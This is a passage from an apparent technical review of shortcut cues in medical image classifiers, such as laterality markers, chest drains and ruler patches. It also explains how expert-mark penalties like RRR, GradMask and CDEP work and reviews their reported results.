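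The researchers then edited some of the images to test what the maps suggested. When they swapped the laterality markers of a COVID-19 image and a negative image, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images, and the odds rose about 700-fold.

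DeGrave and colleagues found more mixed evidence when they trained generative networks to redraw negative images as positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed the density of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, as well as the markers and borders. The detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class. A network could therefore use the real sign, but the images also contained cues that were easier to use.

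Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* that cropping out the markers did not solve the problem. They cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs, then trained a network to separate German COVID-19 cases from NIH patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The AUC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A score that far below 0.5 suggests that some feature of the sources that the network had linked to one class was more common in the other class at the new sites. When both classes came from the same Spanish region, the corresponding AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

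Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried to correct the first network by training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from Stanford. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but the images for each diagnosis still came from a different place, so the network may only have learned to recognise two more sources. Grad-CAM maps did not show whether this had happened.

Some cues came from carelessly mixing images of different patient groups. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list several earlier detectors whose comparison images showed children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could separate these groups by the size of the rib cage. More careful collection may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, but neither in three collections that medical professionals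 had curated. Those tests could not rule out other cues.

### Chest drains

A chest drain, unlike a hospital's token, is still a cue for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at other hospitals. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first measured the effect in NIH images, where their network had an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures and repeats the test with another network and a second hospital.

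Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford. They then built test sets with 300 pneumothorax images and 300 other images, none of which had a drain unless it also showed a pneumothorax. Only the share of drains among the pneumothorax images varied:

| Pneumothorax images with a drain | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
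| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The network did worse at NIH in every row, but the drain helped it at both hospitals. An external test on patients with drains would give 0.811, higher than the internal score for patients without them.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the tests that pasted scale bars into skin images, because the patients with drains are different people from those without. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see, but a working drain shrinks the pneumothorax and makes it harder to see. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, though the gap has appeared in two collections with drain labels from different people. Two data science students with no medical background labeled the drains in CheXpert, so at least this cue can be spotted without a radiologist.

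### Other reasons for a drop at a new hospital

A lower score at a held-out site can have causes unrelated to shortcut cues, such as differences between patients. In the study by Zech and colleagues, all the Indiana images came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Pneumonia in outpatients may be milder and harder to see.

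Labels may also mean different things at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, the software that processed the radiologists' reports counted an image as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sites used stricter definitions. A network trained on the looser definition will appear to make mistakes under a stricter one even if it uses only the lungs. But Zech and colleagues point out that a network trained on noisy labels could do better at a new site where a physician has selected clear examples.

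Even at the same sites, patients change over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a detector whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent test set. The researchers examined possible causes, including vaccination, age, sex and disease severity.

Comparing a network with radiologists helps to separate these explanations, since harder images should lower the scores of both. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight networks, unchanged, on 420 NIH radiographs. Different groups had trained the networks on CheXpert and submitted them to a public competition. Performance was measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, averaged over five findings. The networks scored 0.570 at Stanford and 0.578 at NIH, while the radiologists scored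 0.568 and 0.537. At NIH, five of the eight networks did significantly better than the radiologists, and none did significantly worse.

For an enlarged heart, the networks' score fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at NIH. The radiologists' score also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so the networks' drop may reflect harder NIH images as well as a failure to generalise. Harder images would explain only part of the drop, since the networks lost more than the radiologists did. The comparison is also inexact because a different group of radiologists read each set.

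Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that larger and better collections may have made newer networks more general than the one that Zech's team trained. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because all eight networks learned from a single hospital system and so had no difference in prevalence between hospitals to exploit. The five findings did not include pneumonia or pneumothorax, the diagnoses with the best-documented cues. A cue that both hospitals share would also have helped the networks at NIH. Still, the results show that a network can work at a new hospital without special correction, so a method that uses expert marks has to beat an ordinary network that may already transfer well.

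### Tests of newer models

Many foundation models for chest X-rays learn by matching images to the text of radiology reports. For each image, they output an embedding, a long list of numbers that others can use to build a classifier.

These embeddings still contain information about where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models by checking which radiographs each one represented as most similar. Agreement between models depended more on the source collection and beam direction than on the medical findings. Classifiers built on the embeddings could also identify the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy. The manufacturer result would be less impressive if one company made most of the scanners, because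 guessing that company every time would also score well.

Information in an embedding is only a potential cue, since a classifier built on the embedding may ignore it. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, make this point about patients' sex, which they could predict from the embeddings of all six models they audited. For drains, they tested whether the cue affected the diagnosis of pneumothorax. Each model classified images by whether they were closer to a phrase naming pneumothorax or to one meaning "no findings", and the researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax patients had drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which had done no better than guessing at pneumothorax in another collection, so its score had little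 room to fall when drains were absent.

A later study of one of these models, MedCLIP, found a much smaller gap. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the model's internal layers and reported AUCs for pneumothorax of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But unlike Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, they included 10,494 images without a pneumothorax in the group with drains. If every image in a group has a drain, detecting drains can't help to rank them, so the small gap is not good evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. The drain labels were also poor. Software had labelled the images without a pneumothorax, and when the researchers checked five images, three contained a drain that the software had missed.

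Pedersen and colleagues also looked for scanner cues in a Spanish collection of X-rays taken on machines from two manufacturers. The classifiers' confidence rose in the early layers, as it had in previous experiments with artificial noise spread over the whole image. However, one manufacturer's test images included only four cases of pneumothorax, and they had an "R" marker in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether the network was responding to the scanner, the marker or neither.

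General-purpose models that accept both images and text can pick up similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested such a model on separating normal from abnormal CheXpert radiographs, then ranked the visual concepts behind its answers. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like surgical ink on skin, the wires show that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

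Another disease can also serve as a cue, because patients often have several findings at once. *RoentMod* (2025) tested this with a generative model that adds a chosen finding to an existing radiograph. Adding one finding shifted foundation models' scores for others. This test resembles the paired tests on skin lesions more closely than the other recent audits do, because it compares two versions of the same patient's image. Such a cue would be awkward to mark as irrelevant, because the region that misleads the model about one disease is the region it needs to detect another.

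## How does a mark on an image become a training signal?

An expert's mark has no effect on a network until it changes either the loss or the images used in training. Explanation penalties change the loss by adding a term that grows when the network's explanation conflicts with the mark:

total loss = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · L_exp(E(x), T)

Here x is the image, y is its image-level label and f(x) is the network's score. L_pred is the prediction error, usually cross-entropy. E(x) is the explanation, an estimate of how much each part of the image contributed to the score, and T is the target for that explanation, taken from the expert's mark. L_exp is the explanation error, which measures how far E(x) is from T. The developers choose λ (lambda), which sets how much the explanation error counts. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used this form to introduce CDEP,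 and most other penalties fit it too. If an expert marks a ruler as irrelevant, T is zero for the ruler, so any contribution from the ruler adds to the loss.

Suppose the network that scores melanoma from the pigment pattern and the one that scores it from a ruler both have a prediction error of 0.30, but their explanation errors are 0.02 and 0.50, respectively. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.32 and 0.80, so training now favours the pigment network. But the ruler may be the easier cue. If the ruler network's prediction error is 0.20 instead, the pigment network has the lower total only when λ is above about 0.21.

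### Choosing λ

If λ is too small, the network keeps using the cue. If it is too large, the prediction error has little effect on training, and the network does no better than guessing (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017, *Right for the Right Reasons*). Intermediate values can also reduce accuracy. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, used no expert marks. They penalised patchy attribution maps and accepted values of λ that reduced accuracy by up to 10%. On small everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, though the network became more robust to noise.

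Developers normally try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is a group of images set aside for such choices. If those images come from the same archive as the training images, they contain the ruler too. The ruler network then scores better, so the best λ appears to be close to zero. Dembinsky and colleagues found signs of this problem in their pictures of clothing. Several corrections raised accuracy when the cue was random, but had no effect or lowered accuracy when the cue still predicted the label.

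Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ until the two terms are about the same size, instead of choosing it by validation accuracy. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

Another option is to choose λ on images in which the cue has changed. Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the cue reversed. Dembinsky and colleagues report their main results with the λ that did best on the cue-randomised test images, although their appendix mentions a validation set. Both choices make the results somewhat optimistic, because a hospital can't build such images unless it already knows the cue. It could use images from a second hospital, but a test at that hospital would no longer be fully external.

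### RRR

For RRR, the expert marks the pixels that the network should ignore. With two classes, disease and no disease, the explanation error for one image is:

L_exp = Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d [log p + log(1 − p)] )²

The sum runs over all pixels d. A_d is 1 if the expert marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 if not, so unmarked pixels add nothing. The input gradient, ∂/∂x_d, measures how a tiny change in pixel d affects the sum of the two log-probabilities. Squaring it makes positive and negative effects count equally.

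Using log-probabilities keeps the penalty effective on confident predictions. The network converts its raw output z into a score p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the gradient in the formula equals (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x_d. This is zero at p = 0.5, so RRR has no effect on an image with that score. At p = 0.99 it is almost as large as the gradient of z itself. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x_d, which nearly vanishes at p = 0.99, so penalising it instead would have little effect on confident predictions, including those that rest on a cue. Ross and colleagues found that the log version worked best in practice.

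RRR does not need a mark on every image. In a toy problem with two equally good rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, 5% of the total, to make the network switch rules. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

The main drawback is the extra computation, because the penalty contains a derivative with respect to the pixels and training must differentiate it again with respect to the weights. Rieger and colleagues report that such methods more than double the memory needed, which limited them to batches of 16 skin images when they tested RRR. CDEP avoids the second derivative by computing the marked region's contribution in the forward pass, the same calculation that produces the score.

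RRR can also fail when slight changes to a ruler's pixels don't affect the network's output. The gradient for the ruler is then zero, and so is the penalty, even if removing the ruler would change the diagnosis. Erion and colleagues address this with expected gradients, which average the gradients at points between the image and other training images. Sampling one such point per training step adds only one gradient calculation, compared with 20 to 300 for the older integrated gradients method. Rieger and colleagues found expected gradients too slow to test on skin images, but Erion and colleagues attribute this to errors in how Rieger's team re-implemented the method.

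A score can also be flat around every training image and still change between them. Suppose some training images have a dark ruler and others a pale one. A network could satisfy the penalty by ignoring slight changes to either ruler, yet score images with dark rulers very differently from images with pale ones. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this effect on two-dimensional toy data in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They argue that gradient penalties remove a cue's influence everywhere only if developers also force the whole network's output to change smoothly, which can reduce accuracy.

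### GradMask

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, started from an outline of the lesion and penalised gradients everywhere outside it. In the notation used for RRR, A_d is 1 outside the outline and 0 inside. The preferred version of the penalty uses the contrast between the raw outputs for the two classes, z₁ for disease and z₀ for no disease:

L_exp = √( Σ_d ( A_d · ∂|z₁ − z₀|/∂x_d )² )

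Simpson and colleagues use the contrast between the two outputs because a change in the background might raise both equally. The decision would then stay the same, so there would be nothing to correct.

In a two-class network, z₁ − z₀ is the raw output z from the previous section. GradMask and RRR therefore penalise the same gradient, except that GradMask leaves out the factor (1 − 2p) and takes a square root. Because that factor is zero at p = 0.5, leaving it out means GradMask still affects images the network is undecided about. Like RRR, GradMask needs second derivatives, so it adds a similar amount of computation. This version works only with two classes.

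A network can reduce this penalty without changing what it relies on. Halving all its raw outputs halves the penalty but doesn't change the order of the images, so the AUC stays the same. The prediction error limits this, because it rises when correct answers become less confident. Heo and colleagues similarly found that penalties on unnormalised gradients smoothed the whole network. In the original experiments, which used only 64 or 128 training scans per task, GradMask raised the average AUC by 0.007 to 0.027 on three tasks but lowered it by 0.028 for brain tumours.

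### ActDiff

ActDiff, which Viviano and colleagues introduced, also starts from an outline of the relevant region but doesn't compute an attribution map. For each image x, it makes a copy x′ in which the pixels inside the outline stay the same and those outside are shuffled. The network processes both versions, and the penalty is the distance between their internal activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces:

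L_exp = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here h(x) is the activations at the chosen layer, and the bars mean straight-line distance. The published experiments used a layer close to the output. Shuffling breaks up a ruler outside the outline, so if the network detects the ruler, its activations will probably differ between the two versions. The penalty therefore encourages the network to produce similar activations whether or not the background is intact.

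Viviano and colleagues shuffled the background differently each time they gave the network an image. A plain black background would have introduced a new, consistent feature and changed the overall brightness. The method needs a second pass through the network for each image, but no second derivatives.

Shuffling preserves the background's colours, though. Purple ink becomes purple speckle, so a network that responds to the amount of purple could produce similar activations for the original and shuffled images. The penalty would then be small even though the network still used the ink.

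### Penalising a wrong region or rewarding a right one

Penalties such as RRR have a simple target for irrelevant pixels, which should have no influence, but the target for relevant pixels is less obvious. Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients large in relevant areas but decided against it, partly because they didn't know how large the gradients should be. Also, in many models, even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from the boundary between two diagnoses.

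Reward methods avoid this problem by comparing the map with the mark. HINT, in the version that Friedrich and colleagues tested, computes the average squared difference between a Grad-CAM map and a mask that is 1 on the relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. Dembinsky and colleagues' alignment method compares the mask with only the pattern of the map, so the overall size of the gradients doesn't matter.

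HINT's formula discourages attribution outside the relevant region, but only weakly if the cue is small. In the clothing pictures on which HINT failed, the misleading square covered 16 of 784 pixels. If the map matched the mask except for highlighting the whole square, the average error would be only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network could therefore get nearly the full reward while still using the square. A penalty on the square would target it directly but ignore other cues, so Friedrich and colleagues suggest marking both relevant regions and misleading cues.

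### Training on masked images

The simplest way to use an outline is to remove everything outside it from the training images. Viviano and colleagues did this by shuffling the background and training with the ordinary loss, which needs almost no extra computation. Dembinsky and colleagues kept the full image and added a version in which the average colour replaced the background:

total loss = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · L_pred(f(x_object), y)

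This requires a second pass through the network. The second term trains the network to classify the object when the cue is absent, so relying on the cue alone no longer works. The first term still rewards using the cue when it is present.

A network trained only on masked images has a different weakness, because its training doesn't teach it to ignore real backgrounds. In use, it will receive complete photographs, since masking them would require an outline for each new patient. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the network can learn patterns inside the outline that also occur outside it. This could explain why dark corners affected Pewton and colleagues' network, which was trained on images without them.

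Masks can also introduce a cue, because the shape of the cut-out reveals the shape of the object. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore covered the object with a circle when they trained networks to be uncertain about images with the object removed.

### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned marks into new training images. The expert marks a part of the image that the model wrongly treats as relevant. A program then makes several copies of the image with the same label, and in each copy it fills the marked part with random values, changes it to something else, or replaces it with the same part of another image from the same class. This works with any classifier, including one whose gradients are unavailable, but the training set grows quickly. With five copies per marked part, 1,000 images with two marked parts each would add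 10,000 images to the training set.

Edited copies of the images must weaken the link between the cue and the diagnosis. Suppose every melanoma in a collection has ink next to it and no mole does. Adding an ink-free copy of each melanoma image forces the network to learn something about lesions, but ink still occurs only with melanoma. To break the link, the developers would also need to add ink to images of moles. Replacing one melanoma's ink with another's would do little to weaken it.

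Incomplete marks cause a similar problem. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment on digits, counterexamples raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the marks covered the whole misleading square, but by only 6.7 points when they covered half of it. The original images stayed in the training set, and the edited copies still contained part of the square. Counterexamples also needed many more marks than RRR, which worked with a few dozen.

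Heo and colleagues change the marked pixels during training instead of storing copies:

total loss = L_pred(f(x), y) + α · max L_pred(f(x + ε · A), y)

A again selects the irrelevant pixels, ε is the change to them, and α plays the role of λ. Taking the "max" means finding the change, within a set limit, that increases the prediction error most. One version approximates this search with several gradient steps, which slows training. A faster version uses random noise instead.

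This approach works less well when the expert marks a large area. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with D irrelevant inputs that match the label exactly and one relevant input that is slightly noisy. After training with random noise, the irrelevant inputs still have a share D/(D + K) of the total weight, where K is higher when the relevant input is less noisy. With K = 10, that share is 9% for one irrelevant input and 99% for 1,000. The noise averages out across many pixels, so the model can still predict the label from them. The approach therefore suits a small ruler better than the whole background. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining these changes with a gradient penalty.

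### Training a detector on lesion boxes

A detector learns to locate lesions as well as name them, so its training targets include the expert's boxes. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021), ten radiologists annotated 34,501 chest radiographs for nine findings. Two of them read each image with its written report and drew boxes around the lesions, and a senior radiologist settled disagreements about the boxes.

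The detector first proposes regions that might contain a lesion, then scores each region for each disease and adjusts the edges of the box around it. The image's score for each disease is the highest among its boxes. If the detector finds three possible fractures and scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the image's fracture score is 0.7. Luo and colleagues compared this detector with a classifier that learned only from image-level labels.

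When a detector of this kind is trained, regions that don't match any of the experts' boxes normally count as background. A hospital's metal token therefore becomes an example of "no lesion here", even though nobody marked it as irrelevant.

This method needs more expert work than the others, since the radiologists have to draw boxes around lesions throughout the training set. It can't exclude a cue inside a box, such as a chest drain that overlaps a collapsed lung. Cues outside the box may still have some influence, because the network processes the whole image before it scores each region. Since the image's score is the highest box score, a single false detection is enough to flag a healthy patient.

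### Correcting explanations one case at a time

So far, the experts have made their marks without seeing what the network does. Teso and Kersting proposed an interactive loop in which the expert responds to the model's own explanations. Friedrich and colleagues divide it into four steps:

1. Select: a program picks an image to show the clinician.
2. Explain: the model gives its diagnosis, and an attribution method highlights the parts of the image that seem to have produced it.
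3. Obtain feedback: the clinician corrects the diagnosis, the explanation or both.
4. Revise: the developers train the model further, using the corrections in a penalty or as counterexamples.

The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the clinician runs out of time. In Teso and Kersting's version, the clinician does nothing if the diagnosis and explanation are both right, and corrects only the label if the diagnosis is wrong. If the diagnosis is right but the explanation is wrong, the clinician points out the parts the model should not have used. Ordinary training with corrected labels would miss this last case, because there is no label to correct. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes the same loop, again with counterexamples.

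Interactive systems often choose the images the model is least certain about, because labels for those images are the most informative. But a network that relies on a ruler will probably be confident when a ruler is present, so this strategy could leave out the images that most need correcting. Friedrich and colleagues selected images at random in their experiments.

The explanations can also mislead the clinician. They may be arbitrarily bad early in training, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds. Later, the clinician can correct a cue only if the explanation map shows it, and maps often don't.

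Correction can start with a model that already relies on a cue. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on images with misleading squares for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) before applying corrections. Most methods recovered the lost accuracy, but CDEP and a variant of RRR did not. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose.

Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023) adapted the loop to dermatology in *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*. Their system turns a Grad-CAM map into a black-and-white mask, because correcting shades of grey would take a dermatologist too long. The explanation error depends on how much this mask overlaps with the dermatologist's corrected version. They weight the prediction error by 1 − λ and the explanation error by λ, so λ = 1 means training on explanations alone. Each step needs two passes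 through the network, but the original training images are no longer needed.

Kadir and colleagues simulated the corrections with existing masks of features such as pigment networks and streaks, and no dermatologist took part in the experiment. Training on labels alone gave an average sensitivity of 0.70 and an overlap of 0.10, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the explanation error raised the overlap to 0.127 without changing the sensitivity. Training on explanations alone raised the overlap to 0.18 but lowered the sensitivity to 0.66. Real dermatologists might disagree with each other or miss errors in the maps, and the simulation could not measure how that would affect the model.

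## How do contextual decomposition penalties work, and what did they achieve on skin images?

RRR misses any cue whose gradient is zero. CDEP instead penalises the part of the output that comes from the marked pixels. Developers calculate this part using contextual decomposition, which tracks the pixels' contribution through the network one layer at a time.

W. James Murdoch and colleagues devised contextual decomposition for networks that process text. Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended it to convolutional networks in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018). Rieger and colleagues, including Singh, Murdoch and Yu, then turned it into a training penalty.

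### Following a patch through the network

Each layer of a network computes a set of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before. Contextual decomposition splits every activation into beta (β), the contribution of the marked pixels, and gamma (γ), the contribution of everything else. The two always add up to the activation. At the input, the marked pixels belong to β and all the others to γ. A rule for each type of layer carries the split forward to the raw outputs, which the network then converts into probabilities.

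Convolutional and fully connected layers compute weighted sums. If they add no constants, the rule is simply to apply the weights W to each part separately:

β_new = Wβ

γ_new = Wγ

A ReLU usually follows, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Applying it to each part separately would not work, because the two results might not add up to the real activation. Instead, the marked pixels get whatever they would have produced alone, and γ gets the remainder:

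β_new = ReLU(β)

γ_new = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

As an example, take a tiny network with two inputs, a patch p and a lesion q. It computes h = ReLU(2p − q) and outputs 3h. For an image with p = 1 and q = 3, the split develops like this:

| Step | β (patch) | γ (lesion) | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 2p − q | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Output, 3h | 6 | −6 | 0 |

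The output is 0 and stays 0 if p changes slightly, because the weighted sum is still negative. The gradient for the patch is therefore zero, so a gradient penalty has no effect. But β is 6, so CDEP pushes the network to reduce the weights that connect the patch to the output.

CDEP penalises the patch in this image even though erasing it would not change the output either. The penalty is still useful because the same network would use the patch on other images. For a lesion with q = 1, the output is 3 with the patch and 0 without it. CDEP can correct this reliance on the patch even if the training set contains only images like the first one.

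### What beta measures

In a network made only of ReLUs and weighted sums without constants, β is exactly the output the network would give if every unmarked pixel were zero. In the example, setting q to 0 gives an output of 6. Real networks differ because their layers usually add constants, called biases, and many also contain max-pooling layers.

Singh and colleagues divide each bias b between the two parts in proportion to their absolute sizes:

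β_new = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ_new = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

If the first layer in the example also added a bias of 2, the patch would get two-fifths of it and the lesion three-fifths. The patch's part would become 2.8 and the lesion's −1.8, and the final output of 3 would split into 8.4 and −5.4. Showing the network only the patch would give 12 instead of 8.4, because the patch would get the whole bias.

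A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Contextual decomposition takes β and γ from the position of the activation that the network keeps. A patch's strong contribution to one activation is therefore discarded if a neighbouring activation is larger. For dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, the method applies the same operation to both β and γ.

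These rules are partly a matter of choice, since other ways of dividing the activations would also add up to the right total. Singh and colleagues first tried rules closer to the ones for text, but these performed poorly on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they changed how the rules handle biases and ReLUs.

The ReLU rule assigns zero contribution to a patch that lowers an activation. Suppose h = ReLU(q − p), again with p = 1 and q = 3. The activation is 2, and it would be 3 without the patch. But the patch's own contribution is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so β is 0 and CDEP has nothing to penalise. The gradient is −1, so a gradient penalty would work here. This could matter for the coloured patches in the ISIC Archive, which predict a benign diagnosis. A network could use them by suppressing its response to signs of melanoma, which CDEP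 could miss, or by raising the benign output, which CDEP can detect.

There is some evidence that β reflects what a network has learned. In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) trained small networks on simulated data in which a single known frequency determined the label. Contextual decomposition identified the wrong frequency 0.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% to 4.2% for three other attribution methods.

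The results on photographs are weaker. Singh, Murdoch and Yu asked eleven graduate students to judge from explanations which of two networks was more accurate. On ImageNet photographs, the students did no better than chance with contextual decomposition alone. They did better with a version that starts from small regions and gradually merges them, but its advantage over the other methods was not statistically significant. This version also showed that one network recognised a hockey puck partly from the player's skates.

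### From beta to a penalty

CDEP puts β into the general form of an explanation penalty. For one image, the loss is:

total loss = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · Σ_S ‖β(x_S) − t_S‖₁

Each S is a marked group of pixels, β(x_S) lists how much that group contributes to the raw output for each class, and t_S lists the target contributions. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. The target for an irrelevant patch is zero, so if the patch lowers the melanoma output by 4 and raises the benign output by 5, the explanation error is 4 + 5 = 9.

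Rieger and colleagues also apply a softmax to the scores, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. In their experiments, a single patch can therefore add only a limited amount to the penalty, which is not simply the size of β.

A penalty on groups of pixels can also partly correct a cue that has no location, such as colour. In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. They penalised the contributions of individual pixels, because a single pixel carries colour but no shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. RRR left it at 0.2%, and expected gradients reached 10.0%, the same as guessing. The researchers acknowledge that this was a toy problem, which they could have solved by removing the colour from the images.

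When the cue was a grey square in the corner of the digit images, CDEP raised accuracy from 60.1% to 97.2%, but RRR did slightly better, at 99.0%.

### Memory, time and types of network

Contextual decomposition takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. Training then needs only first derivatives, unlike with RRR.

The saving is greatest when developers start with a pretrained network, freeze its early layers and train only the last few. The frozen layers then output the same β and γ for each image throughout training, so developers can calculate these values once and train the later layers on the stored copies. With RRR, each training step has to calculate gradients back through the frozen layers to the pixels.

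Singh, Ha and Yu describe CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than recent gradient-based methods. That was not the case when Rieger and colleagues trained every layer of a small network on the digits with grey squares:

| Training method | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| RRR | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 |
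| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |

CDEP was slower than RRR and used more memory than either gradient method. The researchers expect the methods' relative speed and memory use to change with larger networks and batches, and report that CDEP quickly becomes more efficient when the early layers are frozen.

Freezing layers also limits the correction. The frozen layers still respond to the patch, and training can change only what the later layers do with that response. If the frozen layers encode the patch and the lesion in the same activations, the later layers may be unable to discard the patch without losing information about the lesion.

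CDEP also needs a decomposition rule for every type of layer in the network. The published rules cover the main parts of convolutional networks and some networks for text. The developers warn on the code page, *deep explanation penalization*, that their implementation may not work for every type of network and that users may have to write their own function to go through the layers.

Contextual decomposition would need a new rule, as well as new code, to work on vision transformers, because their attention layers multiply numbers that both depend on the image. If each number is a sum of β and γ, the product contains terms that mix the marked pixels with the rest, and the rule would have to specify whether those terms belong to β or γ. RRR avoids this problem because software can calculate gradients for almost any network.

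### The experiment on skin lesions

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 ISIC images, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. They left out another 2,247 images because the diagnosis was unknown or uncertain.

The researchers used VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They froze the early layers, trained only the fully connected layers at the end, and weighted the loss so that the rarer malignant images counted as much overall as the benign ones. CDEP penalised any contribution from the coloured patches, which appear only in benign images. For comparison, they also trained one network with RRR and two without an explanation penalty, one on all the images and one on only those without patches.

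The results include the F1 score as well as the AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged lesions that really are malignant), so it is low if either of them is low. Unlike the AUC, it depends on the threshold. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| Training method | AUC, patch-free test images | AUC, all test images | F1, patch-free test images | F1, all test images |
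|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Patched images dropped | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| RRR | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CDEP | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

CDEP did best in every column. On patch-free images, it beat ordinary training by 0.02 in AUC and 0.06 in F1. The standard deviations were below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1, so the lead is probably not due to chance variation between training runs. They don't measure how much the results would vary with different test images.

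The larger gain in F1 could come partly from the threshold. A network that treats patches as a sign of a benign lesion will tend to give every patch-free lesion a higher melanoma score. This causes more false alarms at a fixed threshold but doesn't change how those lesions rank against each other. If that happened here, raising the ordinary network's threshold would have produced some of the improvement without any marks.

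### Was it better than dropping the patched images?

The simplest way to stop a network from learning about patches is to leave the patched images out of training. According to the table, CDEP's AUC on patch-free images was 0.08 higher than this method's, but the ordinary network's was also higher, by 0.06. Dropping the patched images removed about 45% of the training set, including half of the benign lesions, which seems to have done more harm than the patches did.

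Another version of the paper reports different results. Its AUC and F1 scores on patch-free images are 0.87 and 0.56 for ordinary training, 0.88 and 0.59 with the patched images dropped, 0.75 and 0.46 for RRR, and 0.89 and 0.61 for CDEP. In this version, dropping the patched images helps slightly, and CDEP beats that by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. Singh, Ha and Yu repeat the higher figures in their 2021 chapter but omit the row for dropped images.

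CDEP ranks first and RRR last in both versions, but CDEP's advantage over the simplest alternative is not consistent. The ordinary network's AUC also differs by 0.06 between the versions, three times the gain from CDEP in either one. Details of the training or test set-up therefore seem to matter more than the correction.

### Did the network stop using the patches?

CDEP also improved the scores on the full test set, where using the patches should help. Rieger and colleagues take this as a sign that the network generalises better to all images, but the scores don't measure whether it ignores the patches.

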